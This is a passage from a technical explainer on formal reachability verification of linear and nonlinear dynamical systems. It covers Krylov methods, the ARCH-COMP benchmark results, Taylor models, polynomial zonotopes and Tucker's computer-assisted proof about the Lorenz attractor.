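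For the circuit, 98% of the time went into preparing the recurrence, which includes the matrix exponential. SpaceEx has a similar bottleneck. According to the *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report*, it computes the exponential as a dense matrix and therefore does not scale well beyond about 500 variables. Althoff, Bak and colleagues (2019) point out in the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* that the support-function method would only need to compute one vector for each direction, rather than the full matrix.

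### Krylov approximation of the matrix exponential

In models of physical systems, A is often sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. If A describes heat flow on a three-dimensional mesh, each row has about seven nonzero entries, because the rate of temperature change at a point depends only on the temperatures at that point and its six neighbours. But the matrix exponential e^(At) is dense, because after any length of time every point has influenced every other. With 125,000 points, the nonzero entries of A take about 7 MB at 8 bytes each, and e^(At) takes 125 GB. With a million points, e^(At) takes 8 TB.

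A Krylov method computes the product e^(At)v for a given vector v without computing e^(At). By the definition of the exponential, this product is v + tAv + t²A²v/2 + …, a combination of the vectors v, Av, A²v and so on. The first m of these span the Krylov subspace, and the method looks for a good approximation within it. The vectors themselves are a poor basis, because they tend to become almost parallel. The Arnoldi iteration builds a better one:

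1. Divide v by its length ‖v‖ to get the first basis vector.
2. Multiply the newest basis vector by A. Subtract the parts of the result that lie along the existing basis vectors, and divide what is left by its length to get the next basis vector. Record the subtracted amounts and the length in a small matrix H.
3. Repeat until there are m basis vectors, and store them as the columns of an n × m matrix V.
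4. Approximate e^(At)v by ‖v‖Ve^(Ht)e₁, where e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0).

H is an m × m matrix that describes how A acts inside the subspace, so its exponential is easy to compute. V and H do not depend on t, so the same pair works for every time step. JuliaReach uses a subspace of dimension 131 for a heat model with 125,000 variables. V takes about 131 MB, roughly a thousandth of the memory that the full exponential would need. To propagate a direction instead of a state, the tool uses Aᵀ in place of A. Each starting vector needs its own subspace, so unlike model order reduction, the method does not replace the system with a single smaller model.

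A proof also needs a bound on the approximation error. For a vector of length 1, a bound that is available before the iteration starts is

‖At‖ᵐe^(‖At‖)/m!

This bound can be useless in practice. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) evaluates it for a heat model with a million variables at time 50, where ‖At‖ is about 33 million. Even when m is a million, the bound is about 10^16,182,319.

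They use a bound that draws on H once the iteration has run. The approximation goes wrong only because A moves the last basis vector partly out of the subspace. Let h be the length of the part that leaves, which the iteration has already computed. Let c(s) be the last entry of e^(Hs)e₁, which measures how much of the approximate solution lies along the last basis vector at time s. Error then enters at the rate h|c(s)|, and for a vector of length 1

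error ≤ e^(max(μ, 0)t) · h · ∫₀ᵗ |c(s)| ds

Here μ is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, which limits how fast the length of any state can grow. If no state's length can grow, μ is at most zero and the first factor is 1. For the million-variable heat model, a subspace of dimension 544 reduced this bound to 5.8 × 10⁻⁷.

Stopping the iteration when the answer stops changing, as Bak had done in earlier work, can give a wrong result. In the heat model, the initially heated region is about 80 mesh steps from the centre, and each multiplication by A carries information only one step further. The computed temperature at the centre therefore stays at exactly zero, which is incorrect, for roughly the first 80 iterations.

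Early Krylov methods for reachability handled only fixed inputs. Althoff extended them to inputs that vary arbitrarily within bounds. His method computes the centre and each generator of a zonotope in separate subspaces, then adds a box that covers all their errors. This made it feasible to analyse systems with several thousand variables, including a model of a bridge under disturbances.

### A billion dimensions

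Bak and colleagues analysed a heated block on a mesh of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points, which gives a billion state variables. One region of the block starts at a uniform temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, and the rest starts at 0. There are no uncertain inputs. They sought the highest temperature the centre can reach up to time 20.

The starting set is therefore a line segment in a space of a billion dimensions, and the output is a single number. Because the system is linear, every later temperature is proportional to the initial temperature. If the centre is at temperature c(t) when the region starts at 1, its temperature stays between 0.9c(t) and 1.1c(t) over the whole starting set. One simulation is enough to find these bounds, but the difficulty is running one that large with a known error.

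Storing all the basis vectors would have taken about 46 TB, but the machine had 160 GB, of which the entries of A took 56 GB. Because A is symmetric, Bak and colleagues could use the Lanczos iteration, which corrects each new basis vector against only the previous two. They also needed only the component of each vector that affects the output, so they recorded that one number and discarded the vector two steps later. In the paper's text, the run took about 30 hours with a subspace of dimension 5,932, but a table lists 13 hours 26 minutes and dimension 3,597.

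The guarantee covers only the 1,000 instants the method checked, 0.02 apart, and in principle the temperature could peak between two of them. The method also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic without bounding the rounding errors, because the authors considered the available rigorous methods infeasible at this scale. By the definition of soundness used here, the result is a very accurate numerical analysis, not a sound proof about the continuous system. Heat spreads smoothly, so the practical difference is probably tiny.

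The fineness of the mesh matters more. The highest computed temperature at the centre is 0.02966 with 1,000 mesh points, 0.01005 with a million and 0.00877 with a billion. Even a sound proof about the smallest model would therefore give a temperature more than three times that of the largest. This is a good reason to use very high dimensions, although the returns diminish. Going from 125 million points to a billion changes the result by less than 2%.

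The method does not always need a starting set this simple. In general, Bak and colleagues need one simulation per uncertain starting direction or one per output, whichever is fewer. They also analysed 2.7 million copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, a total of 76 million variables, in 79 minutes. Eight variables of each helicopter were uncertain, so the starting set had almost 22 million dimensions, but the property concerned only one number, the average of one variable over all the helicopters. (The copies do not appear to interact. If so, analysing a single helicopter would have given the same answer.)

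### Heat3D in the competition

ARCH-COMP adopted the heated block as its Heat3D benchmark, with meshes of up to a million points and a time horizon of 40. Althoff and colleagues report these times, in seconds, for 2026:

| State variables | CORA | JuliaReach | JuliaReach, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.04 | 2.60 | 0.66 |
| 8,000 | 21.8 | No result | 95.6 |
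| 125,000 | 1,193 | No result | 3,180 |
| 1,000,000 | No result | No result | No result |

*ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Althoff, Bak and colleagues, 2020) lists Hylaa-Continuous as solving the largest case, with a million variables, in 39 seconds and the case with 125,000 variables in 9 seconds. The tool implements the method of Bak and colleagues and likewise checks only discrete instants. It did not take part in 2021, 2023 or 2026, and no other tool reported a result at a million variables in those years. The entry is therefore missing from the 2026 table because of which tools took part, not because the case has never been solved.

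Proofs that also cover the times between steps now extend to larger systems. In both 2020 and 2023, the largest system CORA solved had 8,000 variables, which took 420 seconds in 2023 (Althoff, Forets and colleagues, 2023, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*). In 2026, CORA solved the same case in 22 seconds and reached 125,000 variables, using a new automatic algorithm that combines Krylov subspaces and support functions. Hardware may explain part of the speedup.

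Bak and colleagues expected that covering the times between steps would have little effect on run times. CORA has done this for a system with 125,000 variables, but it took over a hundred times as long as Hylaa-Continuous did in 2020 on a different machine. JuliaReach's results at 8,000 and 125,000 variables are in discrete time only.

### The clamped beam

Heat3D has no inputs and a lot of damping. The clamped beam benchmark has an uncertain input and almost no damping. A beam is fixed at one end, and a load between 9,900 and 10,100 pulls on the other. The state consists of the displacement and velocity of up to 1,000 points along the beam. The tools must prove that the velocity at one point stays below 76 up to time 0.01. In one version of the benchmark the load is unknown but constant, and in the other it can vary arbitrarily within its range. The times for 2026 are again in seconds:

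| State variables | Load | CORA | JuliaReach | JuliaReach, discrete time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Constant | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 200 | Varying | 0.40 | 1.99 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | Constant | 3.68 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | Varying | 5.38 | 70.0 | 1.94 |
| 2,000 | Constant | 37.27 | 3.74 | 2.20 |
| 2,000 | Varying | 67.79 | 869 | 6.53 |

With 2,000 variables, JuliaReach takes 232 times as long for a varying load as for a constant one. Its developers set the time step to 9 × 10⁻⁷ for the constant load, or about 11,000 steps, and to 10⁻⁹ for the varying load, or 10 million steps. The varying load probably needs shorter steps because of the margin in the set D. Every step adds some of this margin, and the additions hardly fade in a system with little damping, so the total stays small only if the steps are very short. Discrete time avoids the problem because the load can't change within a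 step, and the run then takes 6.5 seconds. CORA takes less than twice as long for the varying load as for the constant one, and it selects its own settings. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Reachability Analysis with Support Functions* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2023) describes how upper and lower bounds can replace such manual tuning.

### The random systems

The random systems, which developers cannot tune for in advance, each have five uncertain inputs. The generator places the unsafe sets at the border of an over-approximation of the reachable set, so a tool with a looser over-approximation cannot complete the proof. In 2026, the times in seconds were:

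| State variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.72 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 14.65 |
| 100 | 37.34 | 779 |
| 500 | 7.77 | No result |
| 2,500 | 45.86 | No result |
| 5,000 | 26.70 | No result |

JuliaReach's result at 100 variables is doubtful. The table in the report by Althoff and colleagues lists a time, but according to the accompanying note, the tool crashed on this system. JuliaReach's largest undisputed success is on a system with 50 variables.

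CORA took longer on the system with 100 variables than on the one with 5,000. The table has only one system of each size, and a system's difficulty also depends on its dynamics and on where the unsafe sets lie. The table therefore gives little evidence of how computing time grows with dimension.

All these systems are stable by construction. Their eigenvalues have real parts between −5 and −1 and imaginary parts between −0.5 and 0.5. Even the slowest-decaying motion shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time, and the fastest oscillation takes about 12.6 units per cycle, so any oscillation shrinks to less than a hundred-thousandth of its initial size within one cycle. Because the systems settle before they oscillate noticeably, they test high dimension and tight safety margins but not weak damping.

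### The structure behind these results

| System | State variables | Uncertain starting directions | Uncertain inputs | Quantities checked | Covers times between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated block, Bak and colleagues | 1 billion | 1 | None | 1 | No |
| Helicopters, Bak and colleagues | 76 million | 22 million | None | 1 | No |
| Heated block, CORA in 2026 | 125,000 | 1 | None | 1 | Yes |
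| Clamped beam, CORA in 2026 | 2,000 | None | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In each of these cases, a feature of the problem keeps the computation small. If every point of the 125,000-point mesh had its own uncertain starting temperature and its own limit, the tool would need 125,000 Krylov computations instead of one. If each took as long as CORA's run of 1,193 seconds, they would take nearly five years in total, although many computers could share the work. The results would also take as much memory as the full matrix exponential, 125 GB for each time step. Bak and colleagues calculate that 800 MB is enough for a million variables, all uncertain, if the property being checked involves fewer than 100 quantities.

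Sparsity is just as important. A dense matrix A with 125,000 rows would itself take 125 GB to store, and each Krylov iteration would need about 16 billion multiplications instead of fewer than a million. Physical models on a mesh are sparse because each point interacts only with its neighbours, but a model in which every variable affects every other has a dense matrix.

Damping keeps errors from accumulating. In an unstable system, the factor e^(max(μ, 0)t) in the Krylov bound can become very large. For μ = 1 and the Heat3D horizon of 40, it is about 2 × 10¹⁷, too large for the roughly 16 digits of ordinary floating-point numbers to offset. A tool can restart the approximation at intermediate times, but the reachable set of an unstable system usually grows, which no method can prevent. Althoff's Krylov method accepts unstable systems, but none of the large linear benchmarks of 2026 includes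 one. Instability matters little for many engineered systems, since a working controller usually makes the combined system stable.

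## Why does nonlinearity lower the feasible dimension?

The largest system that any tool verified in ARCH-COMP 2026 has 15 state variables in the nonlinear category and 125,000 in the linear category. The gap exists partly because of the benchmarks the organisers chose, and partly because the methods that handle very large linear systems rely on properties that nonlinear systems lack. The methods used for nonlinear systems instead need much more storage and computation for each added variable.

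### What linearity provides

A linear system without inputs obeys superposition, meaning the trajectory from x₀ + y₀ is the sum of the trajectories from x₀ and y₀. This is why one simulation of the heated block covered every starting temperature. The equation x′ = x² does not obey superposition. A state that starts at 1 reaches 1.67 after 0.4 units of time, and a state that starts at 2 reaches 10, not the 3.33 that superposition would predict.

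In a linear system, the same matrix Φ moves every state forward by one step. The support-function and Krylov methods depend on this. In a nonlinear system, no single matrix works for all states, because the effect of a small change in the starting state depends on where that state is. The effect of a disturbance also depends on the state, so a tool cannot compute it separately and add it with a Minkowski sum.

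Nonlinear motion can also bend a set. Under the system x′ = 0, y′ = x², a state that starts at (x, 0) is at (x, x²) after one unit of time, so the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) becomes an arc of a parabola. Any convex set that contains this arc also contains the point (0, 1), midway between its ends, although the only reachable state with x = 0 is (0, 0). If (0, 0.8) is unsafe, no single box, ellipsoid, polytope or zonotope can prove that the system avoids it, however short the time steps. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019) point out in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* that the reachable sets of nonlinear systems are in general nonconvex. A tight enclosure therefore needs either a nonconvex representation or a split into smaller sets.

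### One step with a Taylor model

A Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval, can follow such a bend. The polynomial's variables are time and the deviations of the starting state from the centre of the starting set, so one formula covers every starting state.

Flow* builds the polynomial by Picard iteration, a procedure that Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, also use. It starts from the differential equation x′ = f(x) in integral form:

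x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds

The solution of x′ = x² satisfies x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ x(s)² ds, and inserting a guess for x on the right gives a better guess on the left. The constant guess x₀ gives x₀ + x₀²t. Inserting that gives x₀ + x₀²t + x₀³t² plus a t³ term, which the tool cuts off. Each round makes the coefficient of one more power of t correct.

Suppose the starting values lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the time step is 0.1, and the tool stops at p = x₀ + x₀²t + x₀³t². It now needs an interval I such that the true solution always lies in p + I. It finds one by guessing and checking:

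1. Guess I = [0, 0.001], insert p + I into the right side of the integral equation, and subtract p. The result reaches 0.0018, which is outside the guess, so the check fails.
2. Enlarge the guess to [0, 0.003] and repeat. The result is now [0, 0.0023], which lies inside the guess, so the check succeeds.
3. Repeat with the smaller interval to tighten it. Here it settles at about [0, 0.0021].

The check is a proof because of a fixed-point theorem. If the integral equation sends every function in p + I back into p + I, then the true solution is one of those functions. In this example the real error is at most 0.0016, so the bound is fairly tight.

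Enlarging the guess does not always help. The integral multiplies the guess by roughly the step length times the slope of f, here 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. If that product exceeds 1, a larger guess produces a still larger result, and the tool has to shorten the step. Strong nonlinearity and wide sets both raise the largest slope the tool must allow for, so they lead to shorter steps.

According to Geretti and colleagues, JuliaReach instead builds its polynomial by computing an ordinary Taylor series in time. It chooses the step length from the last two coefficients, then checks the remainder with a Picard iteration. If the check fails, it enlarges the remainder or shortens the step.

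At the end of a step, the tool evaluates the model at the final time and starts the next step from the result. The polynomial part records how the variables depend on each other, but the interval part is a box, and re-enclosing it at every step brings back the wrapping effect. Flow* can postpone this by tracking the remainders symbolically. In the 2020 competition, it did so over 300 steps at a time on the Laub-Loomis benchmark described below (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2020, *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* on nonlinear dynamics).

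### How many terms the polynomials have

A polynomial of degree at most k in n variables can have as many as (n + k)!/(n! k!) monomials. With degree 1, that is n + 1. Higher degrees need many more:

| Variables | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 36 | 330 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 4.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 42 billion |

The tool needs one such polynomial for each state variable. With 100 variables and degree 4, the polynomials have 460 million coefficients in total, which take up about 3.7 GB, not counting the powers of time. Multiplying two of the polynomials takes 70 million multiplications, even if the tool skips every product above degree 4.

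For a fixed degree, the number of monomials grows polynomially with n, while the size of a grid grows exponentially. Doubling a large n roughly doubles the number of monomials at degree 1 and multiplies it by 16 at degree 4. These counts are upper limits, because many coefficients are zero in a sparse system and Flow* moves terms with very small coefficients into the remainder.

JuliaReach avoids most of the growth. In all its nonlinear runs of 2026, its polynomials had degrees of 3 to 9 in time but only degree 1 in the starting deviations. With 100 variables and degree 7 in time, each variable needs 808 coefficients instead of millions.

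However, the remainder of a degree-1 model must cover every square and product of deviations. For the parabola above, such a model can only approximate y = x² by a straight line. With the line y = 0, the remainder is [0, 1] and the enclosure is a box. More generally, a degree-1 model describes a zonotope at any one instant, which is convex and so cannot bend to follow a curve. This matters less for narrow sets, because the square of a deviation shrinks faster than the deviation itself. Reducing a deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces its square from 0.01 to 0.0001.

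### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA can represent bent sets with polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope multiplies each generator by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of these coefficients, called factors. The parabola arc is then exactly

{ α(1, 0) + α²(0, 1), with α between −1 and 1 }

Because both generators share the factor α, the representation preserves the relation y = x². Kochdumper and Althoff prove that polynomial zonotopes can exactly represent every bounded polytope and every set that a Taylor model describes.

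An earlier version stored one generator for every possible monomial up to a chosen degree. Kochdumper and Althoff calculate that it needs 30,045,015 generators for a set defined by a single monomial of 20 factors, one of them raised to the tenth power. Their sparse version stores only the generators that occur, here one, and a list of exponents.

To use a second-order approximation of the dynamics, the tool must compute products of the set's coordinates. In n dimensions, this takes on the order of n⁴ operations with the sparse version and n⁵ with the earlier one, whereas mapping the set with a matrix takes n³, as for an ordinary zonotope.

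These figures assume that the number of generators stays proportional to n, but one squaring can turn 1,000 generators into 500,500 distinct ones. The tool then has to reduce the set, which loses information just as it does for ordinary zonotopes. Finding the highest value of a variable is also harder, because it now requires maximizing a polynomial over a box, and tools usually only bound that maximum from above.

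### Wider initial sets

The Laub-Loomis benchmark models enzyme activity with seven variables. Three of the seven differential equations are linear, and each of the other four contains one product of two variables. The task is to show that the variable x₄ stays below a limit up to time 20. The competition runs it with three initial sets, boxes that extend 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 from their centre along every axis. The results for 2026 were:

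| Tool | Seconds, ±0.01 | Seconds, ±0.05 | Seconds, ±0.1 | Final width of x₄, ±0.01 | Final width of x₄, ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 | 99 | 299 | 0.004 | 0.21 |
| CORA | 9.3 | 17 | 248 | 0.004 | 0.060 |
| DynIbex | 12 | 29 | 1,820 | 0.01 | 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.031 |

In a linear system without inputs, a tenfold wider initial set gives a tenfold wider final set. JuliaReach's final width grew by a factor of about 10, CORA's by 15, Ariadne's by about 50 and DynIbex's by about 200. JuliaReach's enclosure contains all reachable values of x₄, so the true final width in the largest case is at most 0.031, and nearly all of DynIbex's width of 2.07 is over-approximation.

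Geretti and colleagues describe the system as asymptotically stable, and in the largest case the spread of x₄ shrinks from 0.2 to 0.031 or less. DynIbex's enclosure still grew to ten times the initial spread. The remainders and enclosures that a tool adds at each step can outweigh this contraction, and they get larger as the sets widen.

DynIbex's long run time comes from splitting. It cut the largest initial set into 64 pieces and took 28 seconds per piece, close to the 29 seconds it took for the whole medium-sized set. JuliaReach did not split. It ran slightly faster on the wider sets because its developers chose a lower degree in time and a much looser tolerance for those sets. Flow* also did not split, and took between 1.7 and 4.0 seconds in the last Laub-Loomis run that the 2020 report covers.

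### Why splitting grows exponentially

Splitting a set reduces the error from nonlinear terms because that error shrinks with the square of the set's width. In the parabola example, the largest vertical gap between the arc and the straight line joining its ends is 1. If the tool cuts the segment in half and encloses each half separately, the gap falls to 0.25. The convex enclosures of the two halves no longer contain the unsafe point (0, 0.8), so the proof succeeds.

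Halving the width of a set along all n axes splits it into 2ⁿ pieces, which is two in one dimension, 128 for the seven-variable Laub-Loomis model, 1,024 for ten variables and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Reducing the squared error a hundredfold requires a tenth of the width, and so 10ⁿ pieces. Different processors can handle different pieces, but about a thousand times as many processors are enough for only one halving along ten axes.

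Tools can limit the number of pieces by splitting only along the variables that cause the trouble. The coupled van der Pol benchmark shows both the benefit of doing this and the effort it takes. It has two oscillators, each with a position and a velocity, coupled with a constant but unknown strength b between 1 and 3. The coupling adds the term b(x₂ − x₁) to one equation and subtracts it from another. This term would be linear if b were known, but because b is uncertain, the tools treat it as a fifth variable with rate zero, which makes the term a product of variables. The task is to show that the velocities stay below 2.75 up to time 7.

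JuliaReach solved this problem in 0.4 seconds without splitting the initial set. CORA took 571 seconds and split the set into 13 pieces. Because 13 is prime, all the cuts run along one axis if the pieces form a regular grid. That axis is presumably b, which CORA's developers name as the source of the strong nonlinearity. They also had to place two artificial guards across the flow by hand to shrink the set as it passed, and they report that its size would otherwise have exploded. Ariadne did not finish because it would have needed a very large number of pieces.

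(The text of the 2026 report also says that CORA failed on this benchmark. The same sentence appears in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, so it is probably left over. The results table and the detailed settings both describe a completed run.)

DynIbex took 1,028 seconds, but its result is weaker. It examined five starting sets, each with one variable fixed at an extreme value. It bisected them when it could not show safety, which led to 363 simulations. A box in five dimensions has ten faces, so these five sets do not cover all starting states or even the whole boundary.

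Stronger nonlinearity can be costly even when the dimension stays the same. The 2020 competition used a fixed coupling, which left four variables, and set the strength μ of the nonlinear damping to 1 and then to 2. The initial sets had the same size, the time horizons were 7 and 8, and the velocity limit was higher for μ = 2. These were the times in seconds:

| Tool | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
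| Ariadne | 56 | 9,838 |
| CORA | 8.0 | 122 |
| DynIbex | 517 | No result |
| Flow* | 3.6 | 3,725 |
| JuliaReach | 0.4 | 38 |

Flow* took a thousand times as long for μ = 2 as for μ = 1. Most of the increase for Ariadne, Flow* and JuliaReach came from splitting. Ariadne used 256 pieces, the number that dividing each of the four axes into quarters would give. JuliaReach used 64, splitting only along the two positions. CORA did not split, but its developers again placed guards by hand and reduced the time step from 0.01 to 0.001.

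### From 10 to 15 state variables

Conversely, a system with a high state dimension can be easier to analyze than its dimension suggests. The 2020 competition included a quadrotor with 12 variables and equations containing many sines, cosines and tangents. All six tools handled it, JuliaReach in about 2 seconds, and making the initial set eight times as wide hardly changed the run times. Geretti and colleagues (2020) concluded that the nonlinearity has little effect in this benchmark and considered dropping it.

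This is because only the position and velocity are uncertain, while the three angles and their rates start at exactly zero. The task is to climb one metre, which suggests that the desired roll and pitch are also zero. If so, the controller never tilts the vehicle and all the angles stay at zero. Every sine is then 0 and every cosine 1, so the remaining equations are linear.

The traffic benchmark has ten variables, but five of them describe an exactly known reference trajectory. The other five are the car's steering angle, heading, speed and position. Their initial uncertainty is tiny, for example 2 mm in each position coordinate, and a feedback controller keeps steering the car back to the reference. The reachable set is thus a narrow tube around a known path, in which the sines and cosines of the heading are almost linear. CORA could therefore replace the dynamics at each step with a linear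 system plus an error bound (conservative linearization) and use a zonotope order of only 20.

Run times on this benchmark are a poor measure of how fast the field is progressing. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2022) lists 26 seconds for CORA, which took 152 seconds in 2026 with the same time step and zonotope order. JuliaReach's run time fell from 168 seconds in 2025 to 32 in 2026 with unchanged settings, after its developers had reworked their Taylor-model libraries.

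The largest benchmark in the nonlinear category is the IEEE 14-bus power system, a standard test network with five generators. It has 15 state variables, three per generator, including the rotor's angle and speed. At each instant, 27 algebraic equations determine the network voltages. They add no state variables, but a tool has to enclose their solutions at every step. The model loses power at one bus for 0.03 seconds, and the task is to show that all states return to the initial set within 5 seconds.

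Only CORA completed it, in 299 seconds. To bound the linearization error, its developers used the network's structure to split the system into two parts, and needed a zonotope order of 400. The other tools' failures are only partial evidence about the effect of dimension. JuliaReach cannot handle algebraic equations, and Ariadne cannot handle them in this form. DynIbex can, but it covered only 0.5 seconds of the 5-second time horizon, which its developers blame on the high dimension.

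CORA's result also falls slightly short of the definition of soundness used here. Its developers stated in 2020 and 2022 that the tool does not account for rounding errors, which they consider negligible for its purposes.

### Interval methods and GPUs

Tools can handle larger nonlinear systems if they store less about each set or if the system has a helpful structure. The simplest option is to store only a box. This works very well for monotone systems, in which raising the starting value of any variable never lowers any variable later. Heat flow is an example, since warming one point never cools another. The trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of the initial box bound all the others, so two simulations are enough in any dimension. *TIRA* (2019), which presents a toolbox for interval reachability, shows that the resulting box is the tightest possible.

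Few systems are monotone, but many are mixed-monotone. For these, the toolbox separates the influences that raise a variable from those that lower it. This requires little more than bounds on the partial derivatives of the dynamics. *immrax* (2024) presents a parallel implementation of similar methods and describes them as computationally light, scalable and sound. The box still loses all relations between variables. When Shen and Chou ran immrax on a quadrotor with uncertain starting states, up to 95% of the runs returned an infinitely large set. Splitting each initial set into 64 pieces still left the computed sets loose.

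The tool DiffReach keeps more information than a box but less than a full Taylor model. Its polynomials contain constant and linear terms and, in one version, products of a state deviation with time. They omit all products of two state deviations, so storage grows as n² in the state dimension n, whereas a full quadratic model would need n³. The omission also turns all operations into matrix operations, which a GPU performs quickly.

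They tested it on six quadrotors with a combined 72 state variables, joined by spring-like forces towards the centre of the group. The computation for 2 seconds of flight took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges of 100,000 simulated trajectories. Simulations can only underestimate the true range, so the average over-approximation is at most 37%.

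An arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder, despite its lower dimension. Over 1 second, the computed range of the arm's tip in one direction was 1.23, about twice the 0.63 found by simulation. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the computed range to 0.90 and raised the computation time from 0.05 to 0.39 seconds. Each joint moves everything beyond it, so errors in many angles combine at the tip.

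None of these sizes is a hard limit. How far a tool gets depends on how many variables are uncertain, how strongly they interact and how long the set must stay narrow:

| System | State variables | Uncertain at the start | What keeps the problem manageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laub-Loomis | 7 | 7 | Stable, only products of two variables |
| Traffic | 10 | 5 | Feedback control, narrow initial set |
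| Quadrotor, 2020 | 12 | 6 | Nonlinear terms stay inactive |
| IEEE 14-bus | 15 | 15 | Small initial set, network divides into two parts |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 10 | Horizon of 1 second |
| Six quadrotors | 72 | 36 | Weak coupling, horizon of 2 seconds |

The six quadrotors have the largest number of uncertain variables, but each vehicle has only six, and the vehicles affect each other only through the position of the group's centre. A single system with 36 uncertain variables that all multiply one another would be a much harder problem, even with half the state dimension.

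## Why are chaos, stiffness and long horizons hard?

Doubling the time horizon often more than doubles the work, because the sets in a flowpipe widen and wide sets force a tool to take shorter steps or split them. A set can widen because the trajectories inside it really move apart, or because the method adds states that no trajectory reaches. A better method can reduce the error it adds, but no sound method can remove real divergence, since the set has to contain every trajectory.

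The error a solver adds can make its enclosure grow when the true set of states shrinks. The simplest interval solver advances a box by adding the step length times the range of rates over a slightly larger box. Tucker (2002) points out in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* that these boxes never shrink, because the width of a sum of intervals is the sum of their widths. Under x′ = −x, all trajectories approach zero and the gap between any two shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time, but the solver's box widens by about that factor. After 5 units, the box is about 148 times as wide as at the start, when it should be about 1/148 of its starting width. Tucker's own solver moves the corners of a set separately and encloses the results, which lets the set contract.

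### Lyapunov exponents and the Lorenz system

The Lyapunov exponent measures real divergence. Take two trajectories that start a distance d₀ apart, and let d(t) be their distance at time t. For an infinitesimally small d₀, the exponent is the long-run growth rate

λ = lim (1/t) ln(d(t)/d₀) as t → ∞

A small gap therefore grows roughly as d₀e^(λt). A system with n variables has n exponents because gaps in different directions can grow at different rates. The largest exponent eventually dominates. The course notes *Lyapunov exponents* define a system as chaotic if its trajectories stay bounded and at least one exponent is positive.

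The best-known example is the Lorenz system, a crude model of the atmosphere from 1963:

x′ = 10(y − x)
y′ = 28x − y − xz
z′ = xy − (8/3)z

*Lyapunov Exponent Spectrum Software* lists the system's Lyapunov exponents as 0.906, 0 and −14.57. Their sum is about −13.7, so the volume of any set of states shrinks by a factor of nearly a million per unit of time. But the set also stretches in one direction, so a small ball of states turns into a long, extremely thin ribbon.

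A set that starts 10⁻⁶ wide grows to a width of about 1 after ln(10⁶)/0.906 ≈ 15 units of time. Each further decimal digit of initial precision adds only ln(10)/0.906 ≈ 2.5 units. Splitting the set doesn't help, because the pieces together still have to cover the whole ribbon.

Numerical experiments agree with this estimate. *Quantifying the computability of the Lorenz system* (2013) found that each extra digit of arithmetic precision lets a computer follow a trajectory for about 2.5 more time units, so 420 digits are enough for about 1,000 units. According to *A posteriori error analysis of round-off errors in the numerical solution* (2015), the usual 16 digits are enough for about 40. Both studies follow a single trajectory from an exactly known starting state, so the only initial error comes from rounding. If a sensor measures the starting state to within 10⁻⁴, the limit is about 10 units,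 however many digits the computer uses.

### Tucker's proof about the Lorenz attractor

Tucker nevertheless proved a result about the Lorenz system that holds for all future time. In simulations, the system's trajectories settle onto a butterfly-shaped set, the Lorenz attractor, and move around it chaotically. Before his proof, nobody had shown that the true solutions do this, and the mathematician Stephen Smale had included the question in a list of problems for the twenty-first century.

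Tucker looked at where trajectories cross the plane z = 27 from above. Each crossing determines the next, so he could study a map from the plane to itself. He divided the plane into a grid of small rectangles and had a program do the following:

1. Start a list with one rectangle near the attractor.
2. Follow the rectangle with interval arithmetic until it returns to the plane, cutting it into pieces whenever it becomes too wide.
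3. Add every grid rectangle that the returning pieces touch to the list.
4. Repeat for each new rectangle until no piece lands outside the list.

The program stopped with 7,260 rectangles. Together with their mirror images, they form a region to which every trajectory keeps returning, except those that run into the origin. The region is an invariant, so the finite computation covers all future time.

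The enclosures have to be accurate for only one lap. The program then checks which grid rectangles the pieces touch, and the error from that lap does not carry over into the next. The stretching creates more pieces, but the strong contraction squeezes them towards the attractor, where they overlap, so they keep landing on the same rectangles.

To prove chaos, Tucker also had to show that trajectories diverge. The program gave each rectangle a cone of directions around the direction of stretching, and showed that the map carries each cone into the cones of the rectangles it reaches. To his surprise, some regions contract in all directions during a single return, but stretching during other returns more than makes up for this. Every vector in the cones grows by a factor of more than 2.79 over groups of at most 31 returns.

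It matters that this factor exceeds 2 because a short line of states can break in two where it crosses the trajectories that run into the origin. States on one side of those trajectories go left, and states on the other side go right. If the longer piece more than doubles in length before the next break, it keeps getting longer until its images spread over the whole attractor.

The numerical method fails near the origin, where the motion is so slow that some trajectories would take infinitely many steps. Tucker derived bounds by hand for a small cube around the origin, and the program used those bounds whenever a rectangle entered the cube. The computation took a total of about 100 hours on 20 workstations.

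The proof succeeded because the theorem concerns the attractor as a whole, not where a given trajectory will be at a given time. Proving that x is positive at time 50 would typically require knowing the initial state to about 20 digits, whereas proving that x never exceeds some large bound requires only an invariant. Many safety requirements are bounds of this kind, so chaos alone does not make them unprovable. If the unsafe region covers part of the attractor, however, safety cannot be proved, because almost every trajectory eventually enters that region.

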